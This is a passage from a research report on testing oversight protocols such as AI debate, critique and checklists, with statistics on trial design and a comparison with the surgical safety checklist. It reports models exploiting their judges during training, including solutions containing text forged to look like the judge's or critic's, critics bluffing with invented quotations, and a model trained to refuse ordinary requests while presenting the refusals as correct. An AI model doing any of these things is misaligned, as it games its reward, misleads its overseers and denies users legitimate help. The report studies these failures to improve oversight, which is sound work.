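The experiment cannot show how much each of the two conditions matters, because both failed in the same pairings. The paper describes the null results as failures to use the critic's signal, but the gpt-oss critic was wrong more often than the judge working alone, so there was little signal to use. A judge who tested every objection might still benefit from a mediocre critic by keeping only the sound objections. To separate the two conditions, researchers could pair a judge that checks objections with a critic no better than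 itself, and pair a judge that does not check them with a much better critic.

Scores alone would not show whether a judge is checking the critic's objections. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, but a judge that copied the critic's verdict every time would also score that close. A laboratory can test for checking by planting false objections among the real ones and seeing whether the judge rejects most of them.

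### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to label answers. The developer takes a small set of answers from the intended task, each already known to be right or wrong, then measures whether the critic beats the unaided judge and checks whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The developer uses debate only where the critic has an advantage that the judge will use.

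Suppose a laboratory tries this on 200 old programs. The judge alone is wrong about 40 of them and the critic about 22, so the critic could help the judge. The critic objects to 60 programs, but according to the logs, the judge ran the critic's test on only 15 of them. The laboratory should then change how the judge works before trying to improve the critic, for instance by not accepting a verdict until the judge has run the test. If the critic had been wrong about 41 programs, making the judge run more of the tests would probably have helped little.

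The evidence for the audit is thin. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairings, and they warn that their explanation is a hypothesis that fits their own experiments, not an established law. A trait unrelated to debate that occurred in three of the five pairings would have a one in ten chance of matching the results exactly, and the researchers considered more than one trait. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so the researchers could not fully separate the critic's advantage from more general differences in ability. Another result supports the first condition. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which was better at judging answers on its own, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

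The figures on checking are less certain than those on verdicts. One model labelled 51 to 89 transcripts for each format in the code pairings, and no person has checked its labels. The margin of error is about 10 to 13 points. The fall from 82 to 31 per cent is too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences between judges may mean little. An audit can therefore help a laboratory decide where a full trial is worth running, but it can't replace the trial.

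### Checklists, items satisfied and right answers

A checklist makes compliance easier to see, because the judge marks every item. But readers can mistake those marks for evidence that the protocol improved judgment. Research on checklists for AI models often reports how well an answer meets a list of criteria, which is not the same as whether the answer is correct.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses checklists written by a model to score answers during training, gives the example of an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A good checklist has separate items for whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the answer avoids the word. A model writing the checklist may leave out a constraint, merge two into one item, or add an item that the instruction doesn't call for, such as whether the answer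 is engaging. Even with the good checklist, three bullet points that place the Eiffel Tower in the wrong part of the city would get full marks, because no item covers accuracy.

The most favourable recent result comes from *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), which compares ordinary prompts with prompts improved by a checklist and prompts that have the model ask clarifying questions first. The checklist prompts scored highest on a quality rubric, averaging 7.50 out of 8, and used the fewest tokens. Ordinary coding prompts left much open, while the checklist versions specified the language and the task, so part of the gain probably came from telling the model what the user wanted. That is useful, but a high rubric score does not show that the code works.

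Furuhashi and colleagues came closer to measuring correctness by testing whether checklists brought a judging model's verdicts nearer to people's. They tried six ways of writing the checklists with eight models. In one task, the model chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs, on which human annotators had agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only where the model's repeated verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and writing method.

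In the other task, the judge rated single answers from 1 to 5, and selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. This may be partly because the human experts used for comparison didn't agree closely with each other, which limits how closely any judge could agree with them. Their ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones.

The researchers then took checklists that had made a small judging model agree less with people, and removed the items one at a time. For about 40 per cent of the items, agreement improved when the item was removed, though usually only slightly. When the researchers read the most harmful items, they considered more than 85 per cent of them perfectly usable. Reading a checklist is therefore a poor way to find the items that mislead a judge. Zhou and Tan, whose software generates such lists, caution against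 letting checklist scores replace human judgment in high-stakes settings without careful validation.

### Telling models to use analysts' and forecasters' methods

Forecasting is a cleaner test because answers can eventually be checked against what happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 questions about events that occurred after the models' training data ended. It compared a plain request for a probability with 37 prompts that added a method, such as listing pros and cons, imagining that the forecast had failed, or simulating a debate. Two of the researchers, Tetlock and Mellers, had previously tested forecasting training on people.

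Hardly any of the prompts improved the models' forecasts. Average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, using the version that counts one squared error per forecast. Prompts to start from how often similar events had happened improved scores by 0.011 to 0.014, but the gains were significant only in a simpler secondary analysis. They would amount to about 5 or 6 per cent, close to the low end of what the human volunteers gained from their course. Two prompts clearly worsened scores, by 0.030 for asking the model to use Bayesian reasoning and by 0.033, or about 15 per cent, for asking it to propose, evaluate and select an answer.

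The models seem to have responded to the Bayesian instruction, so a failure to follow it is an unlikely explanation. Their forecasts averaged 20 points from 50 per cent, compared with 13 for the plain request, but were no better informed. However, scoring the forecasts does not show whether the models applied Bayes' rule correctly, and a flawed calculation could have the same effect.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added some from AI companies and other researchers, and included two models trained to reason at length. No prompt reliably improved accuracy. One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, told the model to revise its odds in light of related events, and it made forecasts significantly worse in the main analysis. All these models are now old, and newer ones may follow elaborate methods more competently. Newer models may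 also use sensible methods without being told, in which case a prompt would help less.

Structured analytic techniques have had equally uneven effects on models. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation and finance, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 techniques it could choose from, including ACH. Another model compared and rated the results.

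The largest gain from the techniques was 88 rating points, for the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, and the largest loss was nearly 60, for one of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. Without the techniques, about 365 points separated the best and worst models. But across all 15 models there was almost no relation between strength and benefit, so a laboratory could not have predicted from a model's general ability whether the techniques would help it.

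The ratings mostly agreed with those of human experts, but they measured how well grounded, varied and useful the hypotheses seemed. Nobody scored whether the hypotheses were true. Because each model chose which techniques to use, the experiment shows the effect of offering the library but not the effect of ACH alone.

### The surgical safety checklist

The surgical checklist has a much longer record, and studies of it have measured deaths. In a 2009 study, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent after eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item list. The organisation estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks, and by 2014 almost 6,000 hospitals were using the list or had expressed interest in it.

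Ontario, Canada, decided to publish each hospital's rate of checklist use, starting in July 2010. Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced a checklist.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
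| 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 study | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The lower starting rates do not fully explain this, because the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent among patients who stayed in hospital, who were about as likely to die as those in the 2009 study.

Defenders of the checklist blamed poor use for Ontario's results. The province's hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations at first and at least 98 per cent afterwards, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these self-reported figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, which was based on observed operations, found that actual use fell short there too. Ontario also did not require formal team training,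 which several of the other studies with large benefits had combined with the checklist. Other critics objected that three months was too soon to judge, though Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

By a rough calculation, poor use of the checklist could explain Ontario's result on deaths but may not explain its result on complications. In three earlier before-and-after studies combined, deaths fell by 43 per cent and complications by 37 per cent. Suppose Ontario's teams used the checklist as well as those hospitals did in 39 per cent of operations, the Dutch rate of full completion, and gained nothing from it in the rest. Deaths would then have fallen by about 17 per cent and complications by about 14 per cent. Ontario's confidence intervals include a fall of up to 20 per cent in the odds of death, but only 10 per cent in the odds of complications. To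 explain the result on complications, use would have to have been even worse than in the Dutch hospital, unless the administrative records missed a real improvement, which Urbach and colleagues accept is possible.

Another weakness of the argument from poor use is that the eight hospitals in 2009 achieved their gains without completing every item, as Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out. If partial use was enough there, either Ontario's teams used the list much less, or something besides the list produced the earlier gains. Surgical teams may have changed how they worked together, or staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Urbach and colleagues add that studies of single hospitals are more likely to be published when the results are good. In their own data, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after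 introducing the checklist and three had significantly more.

Neither study can settle the dispute, because both compared hospitals with their own past and neither assigned the checklist at random. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown the checklist to work, although researchers could have randomly assigned whole hospitals to adopt it or wait. If Ontario had done that and sent observers into a sample of operations, it could have learned whether the policy saved lives and whether surgical teams followed it. Its ministry collected completion rates instead. A regulator that required critique of AI output and asked laboratories how often they used it would probably receive the same near-perfect figures, and would learn little about whether anyone had tested the critic's objections.

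## Testing a protocol that a model is trained against

A trial on stored answers shows how well a judge handles the mistakes a model makes today. Once the judge's verdicts become the reward in training, the model starts to make different mistakes, including more of the ones the judge misses. No opponent could practise against analysts' techniques in this way.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts every right answer and rejects 35 of the 40 wrong ones. It accepts the other five because they include a confident statement that someone has checked the result. The judge is right 95 per cent of the time, which would be good enough to pass most trials. Training then makes this statement more common, until all 40 wrong answers contain it. The judge now accepts everything and is right 60 per cent of the time, although neither the judge nor the model's true accuracy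 has changed.

### The training loop

Kenton and colleagues trained a model with debate by repeating five steps:

1. The generator reasons privately and writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge gives eight verdicts on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The two players split the reward in proportion to the verdicts.
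5. The training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It never changes the judge.

For each update, the algorithm compares several responses to the same problem. If four solutions score 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.5, so a typical algorithm makes the last solution more likely and the first two less likely, even if the last solution is convincing but wrong.

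Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The main outcome to measure is therefore the generator's accuracy when it answers alone. Throughout the run, a laboratory should track this accuracy on held-out problems with known answers, along with the reward and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth on the same problems.

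| Generator's reward | True accuracy | Judge's agreement with the truth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | The model is learning the task |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Falls | The generator is exploiting the judge |
| Falls | Rising, flat or falling | Falls | The critic is exploiting the judge |

The reward is especially hard to interpret in debate because it can stay level when neither player is learning or when both are improving at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. The generator improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and the critic until about 25 per cent.

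### What debate training achieved on mathematics

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported that training debaters produced a small but significant gain in judge accuracy on questions about stories the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues instead asked whether debate makes the model itself more accurate when the judge can see everything except the players' private reasoning.

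The researchers trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers also trained it with a judge but no critic and, separately, with the true answers as the reward, to show roughly the best result they could hope for.

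| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

Compared with using the judge alone, using true answers raised the peak by 4.67 points and debate raised it by 2.11, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because the true-answer result comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, debate's share would have been 37 or 57 per cent. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

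They consider the two points less important than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge kept agreeing with the truth for much longer. A developer with an answer key can save the model when its accuracy peaks, but one without a key sees only the rising reward and will probably train for too long. Comparing peaks therefore understates the benefit of debate for tasks with no answer key.

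The transcripts show how the judge failed without a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the generator's solutions contained text made to look as if the judge or the critic had written it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A laboratory could watch for both signs without knowing the correct answers to the problems.

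### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate alone did not produce this stability. In preliminary runs with no limit on the critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, the judge favoured long ones, and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, because when the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and training no longer pushes the generator towards the right ones.

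Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, while leaving the critic's private reasoning unlimited. Training was stable at all three lengths. Even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, but the researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. They had an answer key, so they could see the collapse and test the remedy. A developer working on open-ended research would have to find the right limit without one.

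Instructing the critics did not work as a substitute for the limit. Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both kinds behaved the same way, pointing out real gaps but also quibbling about the wording of problems. A laboratory that checked only at the start of training whether critics followed the protocol would have missed the change.

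Two other plausible remedies failed. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, which should have made a wrong one easier to spot. When the generator wrote short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

A rebuttal from the generator helped only when the judge was weak. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its rulings to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, sometimes inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. Allowing a rebuttal slowed the judge's decline and raised the model's accuracy nearly to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

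### Experiments with less favourable results

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the generator also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The generator can improve despite these objections because its training depends on the difference in reward between solutions. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90 per cent of wrong solutions and 70 per cent of correct ones. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the generator continues to improve.

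Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks. The model in the other experiment had nearly mastered its problems before training, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to hold it back. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. Their tight word limits may matter just as much, since their critics also overwhelmed the judge when allowed to write at length.

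In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in another version of debate, using questions about long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting among responses instead of updating a model. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. It then calculated what would happen if the generator drew *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one with the best score. The chance of keeping the solution ranked *r* from the bottom is (*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*. The top solution therefore has a 2 per cent chance with one draw and an 18 per cent chance with ten.

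Without a critic, choosing solutions the judge rated higher lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs, but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy, but picking the most harmful critique instead of an ordinary one had no detectable effect on accuracy. These results seem to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that was not trained alongside the generator did not help.

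The difference in method may explain the conflict. Selection can only find responses that the model already produces reasonably often, whereas training can teach a generator new tricks that a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also cautions that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too mild, for a better critic to matter. Its method is useful for rejecting bad protocols before an expensive training run, but a good result doesn't show that a protocol will still work when a model is trained against it.

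### Whether a stronger judge is enough

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a judge that makes fewer errors would keep a model from exploiting them, using 12 pairings of a small model and a judge on grade-school mathematics. No pairing raised the model's average accuracy by more than 4 points. In one, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

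Within each family of models, training fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size was a poor guide: after training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted about 37, 67 and 85 per cent of the kinds of wrong answer they would have rejected at the start. Wang also trained both small models with true answers as the reward. This raised the larger one's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no clear gain for the smaller one, so the smaller model's lack of progress may not have been caused by the judge.

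A judge that is more accurate on stored answers can still be easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two related judges with accuracies of 97.9 and 93.3 per cent. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the other in only one.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by exposure, which they define as how often the model produces a given kind of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts one kind 90 per cent of the time, but the model produces it once in 1,000 answers. The judge accepts another kind 60 per cent of the time, and the model produces it twice in 100 answers. With 256 answers per training step, the model receives about 0.2 rewards a step from the first kind and about 3 from the second, so it should learn the second sooner. In the 12 main runs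 where exploitation occurred, the model always began with the kind that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the starting kind in only six of those runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer scores about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each accepted answer if the judge accepts six. A trick that works on a problem the model can't solve therefore has a large effect on training. A laboratory could estimate exposure before a run, but the evidence comes from bad answers that the researchers had taught the model to give, because such answers were otherwise too rare. Exposure also did not predict which exploits later became dominant.

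Combining judges offers limited protection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts while restricting their reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20 per cent, but the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent. A panel of three judges from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three approved, still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent, but this works only if the judge can solve most of the problems itself.

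A trial of debate training should also compare debate with a remedy that needs fewer resources, a mathematical penalty on how training changes a model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that two such penalties each prevented severe exploitation of a small judge, although that judge could see the true answers.

### Measuring whether a protocol rewards the truth

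Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the incentive directly. Their agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it. In a separate run, the AI argues for the false answer, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to that answer. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, so the AI scores slightly higher when it argues for the true answer.

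A judge who believes everything the AI says gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero, even if the judge is usually right because the AI usually tells the truth. The two probabilities come from different runs, so they need not add up to 1. But they do add up to 1 in a debate where identical debaters argue both sides simultaneously, because the judge sees the same transcript in both cases.

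On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on a Brier-score version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24, a judge that read one argument scored 1.23, and a judge that could question a single adviser scored 0.28 to 0.37. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small, and the study used only one judge, GPT-4o-mini.

The AI also argued for false answers because the researchers told it to, and a model that has trained for weeks against a judge may lie much better. A laboratory could allow for this by repeating the measurement at several points during training. Even then, the measure assumes that the AI could have given the true answer. When a model can't solve a problem, it can only choose among wrong answers, and training will favour the most convincing one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that the average score can hide rare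 but catastrophic failures, so they suggest also looking at the worst scores.

### Tasks without known answers

Debate may look more effective in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a judge can often check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjective fields. But their experiment was harder than some real tasks in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and finding a flaw in the reasoning did not prove it wrong. A serious flaw in a research plan might be reason enough to reject the plan.

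Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied general requests, such as requests for essays, without using debate. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained models against the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the strong judge's scores for the models eventually fell. Using larger judges only delayed the fall, and giving a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each request, did not prevent it.

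When the small judges did reason first, the strong judge's scores for the models kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse ordinary requests and present the refusals as correct. It also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which rated its creative writing answers above a Google model's about 90 per cent of the time on a popular benchmark.

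Comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's is a common substitute for checking against true answers. It can reveal that a model is exploiting the training judge, but can't rule it out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge, because a constant bias in either judge could not produce that pattern. But both scores can rise when the model has learned to fool both judges, as it did in Liu and colleagues' work.

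A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical experiment in which strong judges using a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. Training had improved the qualities the rubric listed but worsened others it left out, such as precision and brevity.

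A laboratory can get more direct evidence by hiding questions with known answers among the open-ended ones and never using those answers to reward the model. Kenton and colleagues found that tricks for persuading a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, so the hidden questions should reveal many tricks that work across tasks. They would be less likely to reveal one that works only on a particular kind of task, such as flattering the judge's taste in essays.

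## Designing a trial that can settle the question

The trial of ACH with 50 British analysts was too small to settle whether the method makes people less accurate. The estimated gap between the groups was about 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If the true gap is that large, a trial with 25 people in each group has only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A laboratory that tests an oversight protocol on that scale will probably still not know whether to use it.

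### Tasks, random assignment and a fixed plan

A trial needs questions whose answers the tester knows and the judges don't. Carro and colleagues took true statements about little-known technologies from sources such as NASA, then wrote a false statement of similar length and detail for each. They told participants not to look anything up. Before the debates, people chose the true statement about 48 per cent of the time, so they clearly didn't know the answers. The same statements were a weaker test for model judges, which got about 80 per cent right without help. No subject expert checked the statements, and if one of the "true" ones was wrong, the researchers would have marked good judgments as errors. A laboratory that tests code review can use old programs whose faults were discovered later, as long as the fixes were not in the judging model's training data.

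The trial should then randomly assign judges to work with or without the protocol. Carro and colleagues ran debate and consultancy as separate experiments, with average pay of £16.93 an hour for the main debate experiment and £11.48 for consultancy, so the experiments may have attracted or kept different people. A laboratory can avoid this by recruiting all judges together on the same terms and having a computer randomly assign them. If judges work in teams and talk to each other, the computer should assign whole teams.

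The laboratory should write down the main outcome, the analysis, the sample size and the exclusion rules before the first verdict. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They dropped some for failing an attention check given after the debate or consultancy session. If one format bores people more, more of its judges will fail the check and be dropped, and the groups will no longer be comparable. It is safer to check attention before assignment and keep everyone afterwards.

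The choice of analysis can change the result even when nobody is trying to get a particular answer. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), when researchers reanalysed data from published social science studies, 74 per cent of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent closely matched the original estimate.

Trials with AI also have problems that drug trials seldom have. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One described a model that began refusing requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. The laboratory should therefore use exactly the same version of each model throughout the trial.

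Another interviewee expected cheating, because people in a control group can easily open a chatbot. Suppose a protocol adds 5 points to accuracy, and 30 per cent of the control judges get the same benefit by asking a model for a critique. The difference between the groups shrinks to 3.5 points, and the trial needs about twice as many verdicts to detect it. Some interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty to those who admit to cheating and excluding their data. The laptops are the better remedy, because excluding people who confess undoes the random assignment, as excluding judges who skipped a step does.

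### The smallest gain worth having, and the sample it requires

The size of a trial depends on the smallest gain that would justify the protocol. Suppose critique adds six minutes to each review, and a wrong verdict wastes two hours of an engineer's time. Critique saves at least as much time as it takes if it prevents at least one wrong verdict in 20 reviews, a gain of 5 percentage points. If judges are now right 75 per cent of the time, the trial must be able to detect a rise to 80 per cent.

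The chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of verdicts needed in each is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent and 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. The square of their sum, before rounding, is about 7.85. Detecting a rise from 75 to 80 per cent therefore takes 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16)/0.0025, or about 1,090 observations per group. For a difference in average scores, measured in standard deviations, the number per group is 2 × 7.85 divided by the square of the difference.

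| What the trial should detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.43 standard deviations | 85 people |
| A rise from 75 to 80 per cent, all verdicts independent | 1,090 verdicts |
| The same rise, with ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1 between them | 2,070 verdicts from 207 judges |
| The same rise, independent verdicts, false alarms limited to 0.5 per cent | 1,850 verdicts |
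| A rise from 75 to 77.5 per cent, independent verdicts | 4,540 verdicts |

The third row is the most realistic for human judges. A careful judge tends to be right more often than a careless one, so ten verdicts from one person provide less information than one verdict from each of ten people. The required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of verdicts per judge and *r* is the correlation between them. Here the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Asking each judge for 50 verdicts instead of ten reduces the number of judges from 207 to about 129, but raises the total from 2,070 verdicts to more than 6,400. The trial needs at least about 109 judges in each group, however many verdicts each judge gives.

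Few trials have been this large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 20 people in each of ten subgroups to detect a "medium" effect, a conventional size that isn't based on how much a gain is worth. They recruited more than that, but only 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancy. Since each person gave one final verdict and accuracy was near 50 per cent, the study had 80 per cent power only for differences of about 21 percentage points or more.

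Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 25 people in each group, the observed difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.43, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by about a third or more. A laboratory that uses such a result to choose the size of its next trial will also make that trial too small.

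*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends limiting false alarms to 0.5 per cent, rather than the usual 5 per cent, for new claims about the effects of AI. This limit suits a regulator considering a rule for a whole industry. A laboratory that can easily drop a protocol may reasonably accept 5 per cent, because missing a useful protocol also does harm.

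Whether to use an oversight protocol is a yes-or-no decision, so a trial needs enough statistical power to show whether 80 per cent of verdicts will be right instead of 75. A description of how ten people worked can't show that. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports trying out a test protocol with volunteers, argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies because nobody is using the results for a simple yes-or-no decision. It favours describing how AI changes what people do. That approach suits a small pilot, which can show that judges misread the critic's comments or ignore them.

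### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A difference is not significant when chance could easily have produced it. That can happen because the protocol does nothing or because the trial was too small to detect its effect. The table shows three trials in which judges got 75 per cent right without a protocol and 76 per cent with one, and none of the differences is significant.

| Independent verdicts in each group | Observed gain | 90 per cent confidence interval |
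|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | −9 to 11 points |
| 500 | 1 point | −3.5 to 5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 point | −1.2 to 3.2 points |

The first trial's results are consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit from the protocol. Only the third trial rules out a gain of 5 points, so only it gives the laboratory grounds to say that the protocol isn't worth the resources it requires.

An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. Before the trial, the laboratory chooses a margin, such as 5 points either way, within which it would treat the two methods as equally good. It then tests whether the data rule out a gain of 5 points or more, and whether they rule out a loss of 5 points or more. If the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, the data rule out both, with at most a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring the methods equivalent. A laboratory that only needs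 to decide whether to adopt a protocol can skip the second test, because it would reject a useless protocol as well as a harmful one.

The test can also show that an effect is real but too small to matter. If a very large trial puts the gain between 1 and 3 points, the protocol helps, but not enough to justify six extra minutes per review.

Carro and colleagues mistook the lack of a significant difference for evidence of equal accuracy when they concluded that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. Their groups had 92 and 89 people. If accuracy on the related and debated questions were truly equal, they would have needed about 1,670 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the two were within 5 points of each other, or about 420 in each group for a margin of 10 points.

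### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Whether results changed when the protocol arrived | Practice, new models or easier work may have caused the change |
| Separate groups | Whether the protocol caused a difference | Needs many judges |
| Same judges under both conditions | The same, with fewer judges | What judges learn in one condition may affect the other |
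| Staggered introduction | Whether the protocol helps in real work | Few teams, and rarely an answer key |
| Tournament | Which of several methods does best | The winner may owe part of its lead to luck |

The before-and-after design is the cheapest and the most misleading. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved by 8 points between rounds without any help, so a useless protocol introduced between those rounds would have seemed to add 8 points.

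Testing the same judges with and without the protocol removes differences between people from the comparison. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, the trial needs about 43 people to detect a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 170 split between two groups. Half should start with the protocol and half without it, and nobody should see the same task twice. The design doesn't suit protocols that teach a lasting skill, because an analyst who learns ACH in the first half will still know it in the second.

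Unlike a person, a model can judge the same task afresh with and without critique, because a laboratory can erase its first attempt. Suppose critique changes the verdict on 15 of every 100 tasks, making 10 right and 5 wrong. Detecting this 5-point gain takes about 470 tasks judged twice, or 940 verdicts, compared with about 2,180 verdicts if separate groups of tasks are used. The result applies only to that model, however many tasks it judges.

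A tournament gives several protocols the same tasks and scores them the same way, so a laboratory can compare critique, debate and a simple second opinion. But if the laboratory tests four useless protocols at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one will look effective can reach about 19 per cent. The laboratory should use a stricter threshold for each test and then retest the winner on new tasks.

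### Varying the conditions and letting outsiders repeat the trial

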